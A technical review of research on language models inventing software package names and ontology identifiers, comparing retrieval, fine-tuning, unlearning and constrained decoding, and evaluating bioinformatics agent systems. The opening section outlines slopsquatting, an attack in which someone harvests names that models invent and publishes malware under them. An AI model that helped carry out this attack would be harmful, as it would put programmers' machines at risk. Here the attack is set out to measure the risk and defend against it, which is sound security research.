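PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address publish a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can ask a popular model thousands of programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names it suggests, and publish malicious code under some of them. When a programmer later installs one of these packages on the model's suggestion, the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack is cheap to prepare. Churilov paid about $1,160 to collect nearly 200,000 answers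 from five models.

The attack works best with names that a model repeats. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Only 13.4% of the invented names were within two characters of a real Python package, so a check for misspellings would overlook most of them.

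### How researchers count invented names

The measured package hallucination rate depends on how researchers extract the names, because the name in an import line can differ from the package's name. For example, the package `protobuf` is imported as `google.protobuf`.

Spracklen and colleagues collected package names in three ways. They read any install commands in the answer, which appeared in only about 7% of the output. They also asked the model which packages its code required and, separately, which packages would be useful for the task. They compared every name with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024. The 16 models they tested produced 2.23 million package names, counting repeats, and 19.7% of these were invented. There were 205,474 different invented names.

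Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, but took the names from install commands and import lines. In May he reported that 4.62% to 6.10% of the names were invented. In November he checked the names again on the live registries and lowered every rate by about a fifth. Of the 1,394 names first counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 came from correct import lines for packages with a different name, and another 51 were packages that already existed when the model answered.

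### Rates in 2024 and 2026

The corrected rates for the 2026 models run from 3.63% to 5.02% of all packages mentioned. In the earlier study, OpenAI's models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The table separates the two languages:

| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 2024 | 20.71% | 24.79% |
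| CodeLlama 34B | 2024 | 21.15% | 34.57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2026 | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 5.95% | 2.67% |

DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between open and proprietary models has closed, at least for the strongest open models. All five newer models did better than GPT-4 Turbo in JavaScript and worse in Python. The Python difference is too small to show a decline, because the two studies extracted names differently. The models answered without tools, so the rates do not apply to a coding agent that can look up a package before installing it.

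All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package under any one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Some of the names are safe because the registries would not let an outsider claim them. Four, for instance, belong to a section of npm controlled by the developers of Ember, a JavaScript framework.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues tested remedies on two open models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B. For retrieval, they took the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages, only about 3.5% of the total, and had Llama 2 write five questions that each package could help answer. This gave them an index of 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". For each prompt, they searched the index and added the five closest statements to the prompt.

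For fine-tuning, they used answers from their main experiment. Each of the 560,000 training examples paired a task or a program with a list of packages, from which the team had removed every invented name. They also tried self-checking, in which the model judges whether the packages it has named are valid and answers again if it rejects one, up to five times. The rates of invented names were:

| Remedy | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B |
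|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names much more than retrieval did for DeepSeek-Coder and slightly more for CodeLlama. Combining it with the other two remedies improved the results by less than a percentage point. However, fine-tuning lowered pass@1 on HumanEval from 51.4% to 25.3% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 19.6% to 16.4% for CodeLlama. The models were fine-tuned only on requests for lists of packages, which may be why they lost some of their ability to write programs.

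*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from NovelAPIBench's) retested the fine-tuned models and found larger losses. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 72.6% to 45.7% on HumanEval, and CodeLlama from 18.3% to 4.3%. After fine-tuning, both models had also become too poor at following instructions to be used in the paper's main test, which requires answers in a fixed format.

Spracklen and colleagues do not specify whether they trained adapters or every weight in the original experiment, so the result is not evidence about LoRA in particular. They also do not describe keeping the test prompts out of the training data, so part of the gain may come from prompts the models had already seen.

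### Why avoiding bad names is easier than learning new facts

In NovelAPIBench, fine-tuning had to teach a model names and parameters it had never seen, and mostly failed. The package experiment required much less. Its training lists contained names that language models had produced from memory, so most were probably well-known packages. A model can avoid the 205,474 false names without memorising them if it learns to choose a familiar package when it is unsure, which requires a change in its preferences but very little new information.

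Two other findings by Spracklen and colleagues support this explanation. Models that named fewer different packages also invented fewer, which suggests that sticking to familiar names is an effective strategy. When asked whether particular packages were real, DeepSeek-Coder was right more than 75% of the time about names it had produced itself, while CodeLlama called most names valid. DeepSeek-Coder therefore already had much of the knowledge it needed, and fine-tuning cut its rate of invented names by 84%, compared with 61% for CodeLlama. This compares only two models, but it fits the idea that training works best when it draws on what a model already knows.

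A model that learns to prefer familiar packages may also stop recommending real ones that are new or rare. The experiment did not measure whether the recommended packages suited the tasks, so a model could have reduced its rate of invented names by recommending popular packages of little use.

### Retrieval on eight small models

Djire, Barr and colleagues (August 2026) measured usefulness as well as validity in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, asking for packages for 1,000 tasks in each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

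They first corrected a common counting error. Checking names only against PyPI treats standard library modules such as `os`, `math` and `json` as invented, although they come with Python. This error raised the apparent rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3% without any remedy, but only from 11.5% to 14.3% with retrieval. It therefore also exaggerated the benefit of retrieval, from 13 points to 18.

Spracklen and colleagues compared names only with the registries' lists, so they may have counted standard-library modules such as `os` as inventions and reported rates that are too high. Their filter would also have removed these modules from the training data, so some of the gain from fine-tuning could come from models learning not to list them. The 2026 rates do not have this problem, since Churilov looked for standard-library names among the supposed inventions and found none.

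With the correction, retrieval cut the Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. It also lowered the average rate by 23 percentage points for Ruby and 25 for Rust. But for JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate by 13 points. Gemma 3 1B's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Copying names from a correct index could not raise the rate, so either the npm index contained errors or the retrieved text led the models to add more names of their own. Djire and colleagues recommend checking the index and the search settings before using such a system.

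Their summary states that retrieval reduced the rate of invented package names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, but their detailed results show a reduction in 24. Retrieval was the best method in 19. For Llama 3.1 8B, self-checking worked better than retrieval in every language. In Python, it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 10.8%, while retrieval lowered it to 18.9%.

The usefulness score compares a model's recommendations with a set of suitable packages. Djire and colleagues wrote each task from the description of a real package. The set contains that package and the ones with the most similar descriptions. If P is the share of the model's recommendations that are in the set, and R is the share of the set that the model recommends, the score is:

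usefulness = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the set has five packages and the model names four, two of which are in the set. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4, and the F1 score is 0.44. A model that recommends nothing scores zero.

Usefulness scores were low, averaging 15.5% across models and methods when the set contained only the original package and 4.3% when it contained ten. The formula partly explains the second figure, because a model that names two good packages can cover at most a fifth of a set of ten. Similar descriptions also don't reliably show whether a package would do the job. Still, only about one in seven recommendations was in even the largest set, so most of the real packages recommended were not close matches for the task. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, had the best average balance between avoiding invented names and making useful recommendations.

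Retrieval also helped when the prompt itself contained an invented package name. Such prompts raised the rate of invented names by as much as 45 percentage points, and the rate in Ruby reached 81% to 95%. Retrieval and self-checking remained more effective than methods that only change how the model picks tokens.

These results come from requests for a list of packages, and the team did not test retrieval on complete programs. Liu and colleagues found smaller effects when they asked five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights for install commands. Retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's rate from 8.39% to 5.77%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's stayed about the same (3.25% without retrieval and 3.33% with it).

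### Small effects in Rust

Retrieval had very little effect on invented package names in another experiment on Rust, whose packages are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, indexed the 10,000 most downloaded crates and added five relevant ones to each prompt, along with a list of standard-library modules that models often mistake for crates. The rate of invented crates fell from 21.92% to 20.00% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 19.28% to 18.32% for OpenCoder, but rose from 20.07% to 20.41% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Self-checking lowered the rates by 2 to 3 points.

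The different tasks probably explain much of the gap between this result and the 25-point drop in the other study. When a model only has to list packages, it can copy them from the prompt. Here it had to write code, and 45% of the names counted as invented were standard-library modules that the code referred to as crates. Searching for suitable crates does not correct that mistake.

Some of the invented names may also be counting errors. Five of the ten most frequent, including `tu32` and `thashset`, look like ordinary Rust names with a stray `t` in front, as if the program that extracted them had misread a tab character. Retrieval could not reduce such errors. The security risk is also lower than in Python, because referring to a crate in Rust code does not install it. The programmer has to add the crate to a separate file, `Cargo.toml`.

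### Unlearning invented names

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good answers but does not directly discourage bad ones. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, do both with a method they call adaptive unlearning:

1. The model answers a set of programming prompts and names the packages it would use.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list.
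3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while a third term keeps the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
4. The model trains on the same answers several times, then writes new ones.
5. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it, so that training does not just fix one particular phrasing.

One prompt was a request for a web framework that supports two Python standards, WSGI and ASGI. At first the model recommended packages called `wsgi` and `asgi`, which the check classed as invented. During training, the probability of these names fell towards zero, and the probability of `uvicorn`, a real package, rose from almost zero to almost one.

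The method reduced the rate of invented names from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion weights, and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four programming tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The smaller model's rate of invented names fell only to about 12% when the team used just one of the two parts of the training, either reinforcing real names or suppressing invented ones.

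These losses in programming ability are much smaller than those from the earlier fine-tuning, but the test was narrow. The team trained on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on two rewordings of each. The improvement therefore holds for reworded prompts, but may not extend to new tasks. The team adjusted every weight, so it is also unclear whether an adapter would work as well.

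### Restricting the model to registered names

PackMonitor applies constrained decoding, which Maninger and colleagues used for web services, to package names. Like their system, it needs control over the model's token choices. Liu and colleagues gave it a list of all 706,618 names on PyPI. It does not restrict the model until it detects `pip install` in a block of code. It then blocks any token that could not lead to a name on the list, and it lets the name end only where the letters form a complete entry. Because `google-protobuf` is not on the list, a model that begins writing it has to change course at some point and produce a listed name instead.

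Invented names after `pip install` fell to zero for all five models, and the models named about as many packages as before. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. HumanEval scores did not change because the restriction is inactive in ordinary code.

The guarantee covers only install commands. PackMonitor does not intervene if a model writes an import line and leaves the installation to the user, or lists packages in a `requirements.txt` file. More importantly, a package on the list can still be the wrong one. When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, the model has to continue with a real one, and the team did not test whether that package was useful for the task.

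### What a registry lookup misses

A lookup only shows whether a package exists, so it stops protecting programmers from an invented name once an attacker registers it. PackMonitor would likewise allow the malicious name as soon as someone updated its list. Adaptive unlearning could make matters worse, because the registered name would count as real and the training would make the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for malicious packages.

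Such registrations seem to be rare so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. He did not inspect most of the others, and some people register such names to protect users. His list of names that all the models invent was accidentally public during this time, but these names were no more likely to be registered than the rest. The groups were small, so the comparison could have detected only a large increase.

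The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had contained malware that the registries removed before the test.

A safer check is to allow only packages that someone has approved, or that have a long history and many users. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists more effective than a simple lookup but blunt, since somebody has to keep them up to date. A company that already approves its software dependencies could use its list in PackMonitor, which accepts custom lists. The model's install commands could then include only approved packages, so a newly registered malicious package would be excluded unless someone at the company approved it.

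## Ontology terms and bioinformatics tools

A registry lookup shows that a package exists but not whether it is the right one, and checking that an ontology identifier exists has the same weakness. Most of the wrong identifiers that models produce are real but belong to other concepts.

### Why wrong identifiers are hard to notice

Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, gave four models the names of concepts and asked for their identifiers, with no search and no further training. The names came from four vocabularies. The Gene Ontology (GO) describes what the products of genes do and where in the cell they do it. ICD-10 is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, Uberon covers anatomy, and Wikidata is a general knowledge base. GPT-4, the best of the four models, had these results:

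| Vocabulary | Names tested | Correct identifiers | Share of wrong answers that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.7% | 15.1% |

A program that only checks whether an identifier exists would catch about one in 13 of GPT-4's errors on the Gene Ontology. Identifiers for different terms can differ by a single digit, as do GO:0060219, the development of light-sensitive cells in the eye, and GO:0060519, a kind of cell adhesion in the growing prostate.

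However, most errors involved more than one digit. GPT-4's wrong GO identifiers needed an average of 3.8 single-character changes to become correct. They often belonged to concepts with names similar to that of the correct concept. Bombieri and colleagues measured this similarity by dividing the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "regulation of cell division" and "regulation of cell motility" share three of five distinct words, which gives 0.6. GPT-4's errors averaged 0.34 on the Gene Ontology but close to zero on the other three vocabularies.

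Accuracy depended heavily on how often a name and its identifier appear together on the web. The team sorted the GO concepts into 50 groups by this frequency, and the rank correlation between frequency and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98. When the team repeated a question, asked it in another language or made the output more random, the models also answered more consistently for common concepts than for rare ones. If a model gives different identifiers for the same name, it has probably not memorised the right one. Models newer than GPT-4 may have memorised more identifiers.

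### One phrase, two methods

The phrase "lack of sleep features" comes from a test set for the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). The correct answer is the concept Insomnia, HP:0100785. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OntologyAligner*, describe how their retrieval system finds it:

1. The index contains 44,814 names and synonyms for the ontology's 19,836 concepts, each stored as an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
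2. The system turns the phrase into an embedding and finds the 20 concepts with the most similar names.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol receives the phrase along with the names, synonyms and definitions of these concepts, and ranks them. It puts Sleep disturbance, HP:0002360, first.
4. The search and the model have chosen different concepts, and some of the top candidates are closely related in the hierarchy. The system therefore shows the model that Insomnia and another candidate, Poor sleep (HP:4000064), are both narrower kinds of Sleep disturbance. The model now puts Insomnia first.

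The model has to interpret the phrase, but it doesn't have to recall the identifier, which comes with the entry. The distinctions between terms can also be fine. A person might reasonably have chosen Poor sleep for this phrase, so some of the errors in such tests may be disagreements with the people who labelled the phrases.

A fine-tuned model without an index receives only the phrase, so it has to connect the phrase with insomnia and then write 0100785 from memory. Suppose it makes the right connection 90% of the time and gets each digit right 95% of the time. The chance that all seven digits are right is 0.95⁷, or 70%, so the whole answer is right 63% of the time. Someone who sees a wrong code cannot tell whether the model connected the phrase with the wrong term or got a digit wrong.

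A third design relies on the model to recall term names but not their identifiers. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* describes a competition entry of this kind from the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston. A program looked up each phrase in a dictionary of HPO terms. If it found no match, GPT-4 suggested the standard HPO name for the phrase, and the program looked that up instead. This approach suits language models because HPO names are common in biomedical articles, while HPO codes are extremely rare.

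### How accurate retrieval is

Retrieval for the HPO has become more elaborate since 2024. *A Simplified Retriever to Improve Accuracy of Phenotype Normalizations* (2024) added 20 possible matches to a prompt asking GPT-4o for the best HPO term and its identifier. *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* describes RAG-HPO, which handles whole clinical texts. A language model first extracts the phrases that describe abnormalities. For each phrase, a search finds the 20 most similar of 54,000 indexed entries, and the model chooses the HPO term. Some of the indexed phrases are additional wordings that language models wrote, which help the search match descriptions that the ontology does not list.

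Song and colleagues tested RAG-HPO against their own system on 13,390 phrases from seven datasets, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model in both. The phrases had already been extracted, so the test covers only the step from phrase to identifier:

| Method | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Search alone, general embeddings | 80.82% |
| Search alone, embeddings adapted to the HPO | 82.58% |
| RAG-HPO, original embeddings | 79.66% |
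| RAG-HPO, newer general embeddings | 81.68% |
| OntologyAligner with general embeddings | 85.97% |
| OntologyAligner without the hierarchy step | 86.65% |
| OntologyAligner, complete | 86.75% |

The top search result alone, without a language model, is already right for four phrases in five. GPT-5.6 Sol adds about four points in OntologyAligner but less than one in RAG-HPO with the same general embeddings. One possible reason is that RAG-HPO retrieves 20 phrases, several of which may belong to the same concept, while OntologyAligner retrieves 20 different concepts. The hierarchy step that corrected "lack of sleep features" added only about 13 correct matches overall.

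The adapted embeddings are themselves a product of training, although the language model stays unchanged. Song and colleagues multiply every embedding by a matrix and train that matrix on the ontology's own synonyms. The main part of the loss for each name is:

loss = −log( e^(s/0.05) / (e^(s/0.05) + Σ e^(n/0.05)) )

Here s is the similarity to the closest other name of the same concept, and the sum covers the similarities n to ten concepts that are easy to confuse with it. If s is 0.80 and the only such concept has a similarity of 0.75, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers n to 0.65, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. Training therefore moves the names of a concept closer together and away from the names of similar concepts, which added 1.8 points to search accuracy.

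On a balanced set of 2,100 phrases, the choice of language model made little difference to accuracy, which was 88.6% with Claude Opus 5, 87.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.5% and 87.2% with two versions of DeepSeek V4. Replacing the embedding model with one of three older biomedical models lowered accuracy to about 82%. The number of candidates hardly mattered once there were at least three, so a much shorter prompt would work about as well.

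The wording of the phrase mattered far more. The table sorts the phrases by how many words they share with the closest name or synonym of the correct concept:

| Words shared with an indexed name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 99.92% |
| Many | 84.06% |
| Few | 74.58% |
| None | 58.13% |

Accuracy also fell from 91.9% for single words to 73.2% for phrases of four or more words. A hospital whose doctors write in long, informal phrases would therefore probably get lower accuracy than the average.

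The method also worked on other vocabularies after the team built a new index and trained a new matrix for each. It chose the right concept for 97.7% of 256 phrases about rare diseases, 92.2% of 960 phrases from a general disease collection and 94.1% of 767 species names.

### Concepts missing from the index

None of these experiments removed concepts from the index, so they do not measure the effect of a missing concept. The closest figure is the 58.13% for phrases that share no words with an indexed name, but in those cases the index still contained the right concept.

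If the concept itself is absent, the right identifier cannot be among the candidates. The 2024 prompt has the model pick the best of the listed matches, with no option to answer "none of these". OntologyAligner likewise ranks whatever the search returns. Both would return a valid code for some other concept, so the accuracy on missing pages in the accuracy formula for gaps would be close to zero.

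The hierarchy could make such an error less serious. If Insomnia were missing, a system could answer with the broader concept Sleep disturbance, which is true of the patient but less specific. The tests would count this answer as wrong, just like an unrelated concept. A prompt that lets the model reject every candidate or choose a broader concept would probably be safer. It needs testing, though, because models that can abstain may also reject correct candidates.

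Outdated identifiers are a smaller problem than outdated function names because the HPO keeps old identifiers as alternatives for the current concept. Of the 13,390 test phrases, 7,355 had more than one accepted identifier. An old index will still lack new concepts, but many of the identifiers it returns will remain usable.

### Training a model to recall identifiers

In the final version of their study, published in April 2026, Pericharla and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on 600 name-code pairs from each of several vocabularies. They tested each adapter on the same 600 pairs and on 600 withheld pairs that were about as common in biomedical articles.

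Human genes allow a particularly clean comparison, because each gene has both a symbol that resembles its name and an arbitrary number. TP53, for example, also has the number HGNC:11998. The table gives accuracy before and after training:

| Task | Trained pairs | Withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HPO name to identifier | 0.5% → 21.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| GO name to identifier | 1.0% → 43.6% | 1.6% → 1.5% |
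| Gene name to number | 0.0% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% |
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% → 98.8% | 83.5% → 87.4% |

The model learned some of the arbitrary identifiers it was trained on but almost none of those withheld from training. It did improve on withheld gene symbols, which it could partly infer from the gene names or may have learned earlier. It improved more at giving the name for a symbol, with accuracy on withheld pairs rising from 48.9% to 69.9%.

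The embeddings inside Llama 3.1 8B show the same difference. In an earlier version of the study, from October 2025, Pericharla and colleagues found that gene names had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 with their own symbols and 0.48 with other symbols. The names of HPO and GO terms were no closer to their own identifiers than to others.

The trained model beat GPT-4o on HPO identifiers (21.2% against 8.8%) and GO identifiers (43.6% against 33.3%) when tested on pairs from its training data, but it was far behind GPT-4o on withheld pairs.

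The model learned common identifiers more easily than rare ones. The HPO codes it learned in training occurred an average of 2.5 times in PubMed Central, the archive of biomedical articles, compared with 0.6 times for those it failed to learn. For GO, the averages were 15.0 and 3.1. The team had left out identifiers that never appear in the literature, so results for the whole ontology would probably be worse. The 2025 version of the study used only 200 pairs and did not mention this exclusion. Its adapter learned 2.5% of the HPO codes but 77% of the GO codes, which all came from the part of GO that describes locations in the cell, so the result depends heavily on the choice of terms.

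The adapter missed nearly four-fifths of the HPO codes. Lack of storage doesn't explain this, since 600 seven-digit codes contain only about 14,000 bits. The model also saw every pair 100 times, in five wordings over 20 epochs, though all five wordings ended in the same digits. The learning rate may have been too low or the training too short. Pericharla and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout and cite other work in which up to 100 epochs improved recall of difficult HPO terms.

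Training on all 18,800 HPO terms would be affordable. Each training run in this study cost about $0.65, and at the same price per pair, the full set would cost roughly $20. Nobody in the study tried this, and an adapter that stored every code might confuse similar codes or damage the model's other knowledge.

The models were also much worse at going from a code to its name. After training in that direction, Llama 3.1 8B named 0% of the HPO concepts and 5.9% of the GO concepts it was trained on. GPT-4o, without this training, named 0% and 17.0%, respectively. A model therefore cannot reliably check an HPO code by converting it back to a name, but a program with a copy of the ontology can look up the name.

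No experiment here tests retrieval and fine-tuning on the same terms with the same model. The closest comparison is on names that match the ontology exactly. OntologyAligner got 99.92% of these right, while the fine-tuned Llama got 21.2% of its studied HPO names right. The models differ greatly in size, but matching an exact name hardly requires a language model, because a dictionary lookup would find it. Pericharla and colleagues consider retrieval and lookup more reliable for practical use, and describe their training experiments as a way to study how models acquire facts.

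### Documentation and ontologies in BioAgents

Bioinformatics tools combine the problems of software documentation with those of scientific vocabularies. A researcher has to choose suitable programs, write commands with the right options, and pass files and identifiers from one program to the next. In *BioAgents*, Mehandru, Hall and colleagues (2025) built a system for these tasks from three copies of Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft.

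The team fine-tuned one copy with QLoRA, the low-memory form of LoRA. This copy learned from the command-line help text for the available versions of 50 popular tools, plus names and descriptions from the Software Ontology, a vocabulary of scientific software. A second copy retrieved text from an index of ontology entries and documentation from nf-core, a collection of ready-made bioinformatics workflows. The third copy, without extra training, combined the two answers into one.

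The article is inconsistent about which ontology the index contained. Its introduction names EDAM, a vocabulary for bioinformatics data and operations, but its description of the retrieval system names the Sequence Ontology. EDAM seems more likely because the datasets section lists it among the downloads.

The test had three levels of difficulty. The easy task was to measure the quality of raw sequencing data, and the medium task was to align RNA sequences with a human reference genome. The hard task was to assemble and annotate coronavirus genomes and identify variants. Each level had a conceptual question about the steps and a request for code, six questions in all.

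Five bioinformaticians with at least five years' experience answered the same six questions. A co-author then scored their answers and the system's from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness. With so few questions and only one rater, who was not independent, the results demonstrate the system more than they measure its performance.

BioAgents did about as well as the experts on the conceptual questions at every difficulty level. Its code was as accurate as theirs on the easy task, although it sometimes included false information about tools. On the medium task, it struggled to produce complete workflows. On the hard task, it wrote an outline of the steps instead of code and scored 2 for accuracy, compared with 4 for the experts. The combining model could send weak answers back for another attempt, but answers that went through more rounds tended to get lower ratings.

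Mehandru and colleagues credit the conceptual results largely to fine-tuning. They blame the poor code on gaps in the indexed workflows and on training data that covered too few tools and programming languages. Both explanations are plausible, but the team tested only the complete system, so the experiment cannot confirm either.

To separate the effects of fine-tuning and retrieval, the team would have to give the same questions to Phi-3 alone, with fine-tuning, with retrieval, and with both. If Phi-3 alone matched the experts on the conceptual questions, that result could not be credited to fine-tuning. If Phi-3 with only retrieval wrote better code than Phi-3 with both, the problem might be in the fine-tuned model or in the step that combines the answers. The team says it would like to compare the system with versions that use only retrieval or only fine-tuning.

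Even with those comparisons, the team would still have to add the missing workflow to the index and ask the same question again to show that gaps caused the failures. The other explanation would need a similar test with more varied training data. The authors suggest retrieving several documents instead of relying on the top results, so the search may also have missed workflows that were in the index. Or Phi-3 may be too small to write a long workflow, whatever documentation it has.

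Help text can also go straight into the prompt. In *Prompt-based bioinformatic pipeline generation for a multi-step metaviral workflow*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to write commands for six tools that analyse viral genomes, ten times per tool. GPT-4 and GPT-4o often failed with the newer tools, but were right almost every time when the prompt included the tool's README file, the introductory documentation in its code repository. ChatGPT-5 did well without the README.

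GPT-4o sometimes failed to fit a new tool into an existing workflow even when it had the documentation. With VirSorter2, which has many options, it failed four times out of ten without the README and twice with it. The test did not include fine-tuning, but it suggests that developers should try putting the help text in the prompt before training on it. The prompt can also include only the text for the installed version, whereas BioAgents' training mixed several versions of each tool in the same weights.

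### Separate retrieval of plans and commands in BioMaster

BioMaster (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a later bioinformatics system, uses retrieval without fine-tuning. It has two indexes, one for workflows, which describe the steps of an analysis and suitable tools for each, and one for technical details such as installation commands, parameters and solutions to common errors.

The system searches the workflow index when it plans an analysis, and the technical index when it writes a command or repairs one that failed. For example, in a study of how DNA folds inside the cell, the workflow index could supply the order of the steps, and the technical index could supply the exact options for each program. One agent plans, a second writes and runs commands, a third corrects errors, and a fourth checks that the expected output files exist and have the right format.

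Su and colleagues tested the system on 49 tasks with 102 tools, using OpenAI's o1 model from December 2024. Each system had up to five attempts per task and passed if one of them worked:

| System | Documentation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| BioMaster | Workflows and commands, in separate indexes | 47 (95.9%) |
| Single agent | The same material in one index | 24 (49.0%) |
| AutoBA, an earlier system | Commands only | 13 (26.5%) |
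| ChatGPT | None | 12 (24.5%) |

The single agent completed twice as many tasks as ChatGPT, so the documentation probably helped a great deal. But the agent completed only about half as many as BioMaster, which had the same documentation. The agent's searches often returned general descriptions of workflows when it needed exact parameters. Separate indexes keep these irrelevant results out of the prompt.

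The comparison does not show how much of BioMaster's lead comes from the separate indexes, because the single agent also lacked BioMaster's correcting and checking agents. Error correction clearly mattered, since in one test the complete system finished a gene activity analysis in all five runs, while a version without the correcting agent failed partway through every time.

Su and colleagues also tested five recently released tools that were probably absent from the model's training data. BioMaster ran all five, while AutoBA ran two and ChatGPT one. Adding a well-documented tool to the index usually takes a person less than ten minutes, and the slowest case took under an hour. If a tool is missing from the index, BioMaster relies on what the language model already knows. Su and colleagues say this is less reliable but give no success rate, so the effect of a coverage gap is unmeasured here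 too.

Tests with open models support the suspicion that BioAgents' model was too small. With the same indexes and agents, BioMaster completed 24 of 26 tasks using GPT-oss-120B, which has about 120 billion weights, but only 10 using Qwen3-30B. The smaller model usually completed short tasks but often failed long ones, for example by leaving out steps or repeatedly trying to install software from a nonexistent repository. BioAgents' version of Phi-3 has about 4 billion weights, so it might have failed the hard task even with a complete index.

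A task in this benchmark counts as complete if the workflow was appropriate, the programs ran without errors and the output files were valid, even if the scientific result was wrong. In one run with GPT-oss-120B, a script required a list containing only Entrez gene IDs, but the previous step had produced a mixture of gene symbols and identifiers from mice and humans. The workflow completed every step, but the script could not match the genes correctly, so the final result was unreliable.
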